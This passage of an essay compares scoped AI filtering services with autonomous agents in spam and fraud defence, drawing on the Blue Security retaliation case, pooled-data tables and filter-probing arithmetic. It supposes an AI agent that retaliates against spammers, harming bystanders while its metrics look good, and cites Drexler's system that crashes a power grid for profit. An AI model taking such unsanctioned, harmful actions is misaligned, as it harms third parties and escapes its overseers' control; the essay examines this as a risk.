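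Gwern's argument about learning counts against services only when learning requires action in the outside world. Many of his examples are choices inside a program or its training, such as which part of an image to examine closely, which examples to study next or how many layers a network should have. A filter that makes such choices can still be a scoped classifier.

Defenders already take some actions in order to learn. They set up spam traps, and Stripe let through a random share of the payments it would have blocked. People chose these methods, and simple programs carry them out. An agent might think of better experiments, but nobody has measured how much more it would learn.

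Ngo's worry that some tasks don't divide into parts has hardly applied to spam filtering, where scoring a message is easy to separate from improving the filter. Email may therefore be an unusually favourable case for services. But to recognise an investment scam, a bank may need to combine a customer's payments, her phone calls and her explanation of what she is doing. Separate programs that each see only one of these could miss a scam that a single investigator would notice.

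### Blue Security's retaliation

An agent with the engineers' access could also strike back at spammers, which a filter can't do. People have tried striking back, and the results were bad for the defender.

Blue Security was an Israeli company that kept a list of people who didn't want spam. Redmond Channel Partner's *Blue Security Shuts Down AntiSpam Service* (2006) explains that spammers were supposed to remove the listed addresses before each mailing. If they didn't, a program called Blue Frog on the members' computers automatically sent complaints to the spammers. Hundreds of thousands of complaints at once could take a website offline, and critics said the tactic resembled a denial-of-service attack, which disables a site by flooding it with traffic.

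The tactic had some success at first. *Spammers Win One* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a news report that traffic from 522,000 customers disrupted spammers' mailings and led a handful of known spammers to comply. Virus Bulletin's *Blue Frog croaks but may rise again* (2006) also says some spam companies agreed to stop mailing the customers.

In April 2006 other spammers began sending threats to Blue Security's members. The Register's *Blue Security calls it quits after attack by renegade spammer* (2006) describes what followed, largely from the company's account. A Russian-speaking spammer known as PharmaMaster bribed an employee of a large internet carrier to cut off traffic to Blue Security's website, which became unreachable outside Israel. The company directed visitors to its blog, which was hosted by Six Apart. PharmaMaster then attacked Six Apart with a botnet and knocked its customers' blogs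 offline. According to Computerwoche's *Blue Security waves white flag*, the attacks also disrupted Tucows, which helps computers find websites by name, and five companies that hosted Blue Security's servers.

The company gave up in the middle of May. Its chief executive, Eran Reshef, told The Register that he had not expected PharmaMaster to attack so many organisations. The same article quotes his reason for closing, that the company's users "never signed up for this kind of thing". In *Security company loses spat with spammers* (2006), he says that a small Israeli company can't fight a world war on the internet. TechNewsWorld's *Blue Security Shutters After Brutal Spam Attack* quotes a statement that the company was ending all its anti-spam work. A further attack took down even its farewell message, along with many bystanders' sites, according to eWeek's *The Secret Anti Spammer Death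 Squads*. The column describes some of the claims attributed to Reshef as self-congratulatory, including a chat in which PharmaMaster supposedly said that the company had found the secret to stopping spam.

Blue Frog always responded in the same way, which people had chosen, so it was not a goal-pursuing system. The case still shows what can happen when a defender does more than filter. A spammer who meets a good filter has little to gain by attacking its maker, since other companies' filters will still block him. Blue Security threatened a spammer's business directly, and he stopped behaving like someone who wanted easy profit.

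Blue Security's failure doesn't show that active measures always fail. Card networks also went after spammers' income, by pressing the banks that handled their payments, and that seems to have reduced pharmacy spam. But Visa could make rules for those banks, whereas Blue Security had no authority over spammers and too little capacity to withstand an attack that a much larger company might have survived.

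An AI agent with the goal of reducing its customers' spam might well have chosen the same tactic. For a while its measurements would have looked good, because some spammers did comply. Those measurements would not have included the harm to Six Apart's bloggers. Drexler describes a more extreme case, in which a learning system with internet access that has to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. Human judgement is no guarantee against such harm, since Reshef also failed to foresee what would happen to bystanders. But people had plenty of time to consider whether to retaliate, and Blue Security would not have lost to a rival by taking an extra week to think.

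### Pooled data and control of the channel

One objection to the claim that other contests are similar is that email providers and card issuers had unusual advantages. They saw an enormous number of attacks, and every message or payment had to pass through their systems.

Suppose a new phishing message is sent to a provider's million customers one after another. One recipient in ten reports it, and the filter blocks it after 200 reports. By then about 2,000 people, or 0.2% of customers, have received it. A firm that ran its own filter for 500 employees would collect only 50 reports, too few to block the message, so all 500 would receive it. If a spy sends one message to one official, there will be at most one report, and it will probably come too late.

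A bank has less control over authorised payment scams than over stolen cards. The scammer persuades the customer on the phone or on social media, where the bank can't see it, and the customer may insist on paying. The table compares four contests on these advantages and on the conditions from the earlier objections.

| Contest | Defender sees many similar attacks | Defender can block an attack it detects | Victim can recover from a miss | Adversary stops when it no longer pays |
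|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft with card details | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Authorised payment scams | Partly | Partly | Often not | Yes |
| Spying on one official's email | No | Yes | Often not | Not necessarily |

Supporters of the argument can reply that these advantages aren't unique to email and cards. Any company that supplies the same service to many customers can pool their experience, as makers of self-driving cars do in Drexler's example. The comparison is therefore reasonable for some contests, but someone has to check the conditions for each one.

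Meeting all the conditions isn't enough either. American debit card issuers had access to pooled data and could refuse any payment, yet their loss rate more than doubled, possibly because merchants and cardholders bore a growing share of the losses.

### An adversary who tests every release

Most criminals can't examine a filter before they attack it, which gives defenders another advantage. A final thought experiment removes that advantage by supposing that an adversary gets a copy of every new version before it goes live.

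A spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiment typically needed 25,000 test messages, which would take 17 days to send at one a minute. With a copy of the filter and a computer that runs 1,000 tests a second, the spammer could finish in 25 seconds. Every message the spammer then sends will get through, however accurate the filter is on other people's spam. Spammers are already close to this position with SpamAssassin, whose rules are public.

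Faster retraining doesn't help much if thieves test each new model in advance, because they have another method ready as soon as it goes live. In the earlier example, thieves needed 60 days to find a new method, and a bank that responded in three days lost an average of $900 a day. With advance testing, all 200 daily payments of $100 get through, and the bank loses $20,000 a day indefinitely.

The bank could attack its own models before releasing them. Drexler recommends this kind of adversarial check, and a program that searches for weaknesses and returns a list performs a bounded task. But the adversary can search the repaired model too, so the check helps only if it makes his search much longer. Replacing the engineers with an AI agent wouldn't solve the problem either if the adversary can still test whatever the agent releases.

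What the bank needs is a defence that he can't test in advance, and chance is the simplest one. Suppose it phones the cardholder about a random 10% of online purchases from shops where the card is new. The thief can know this rule in full and still not know which purchases the bank will check. The chance that 20 fraudulent payments all escape is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%,

so the bank has an 88% chance of discovering the new method within 20 payments. At 200 payments a day, that takes less than two and a half hours. The price is that one in ten honest purchases of this kind also leads to a phone call.

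The thief would probably respond by making one payment of $2,000 instead of 20 payments of $100, since a single payment has a 90% chance of escaping. Somebody at the bank would then have to notice the change and start checking large payments more often. An AI agent might notice it sooner than an engineer would, but the bank would again have to weigh the hours the agent saved against the cost of its mistakes.
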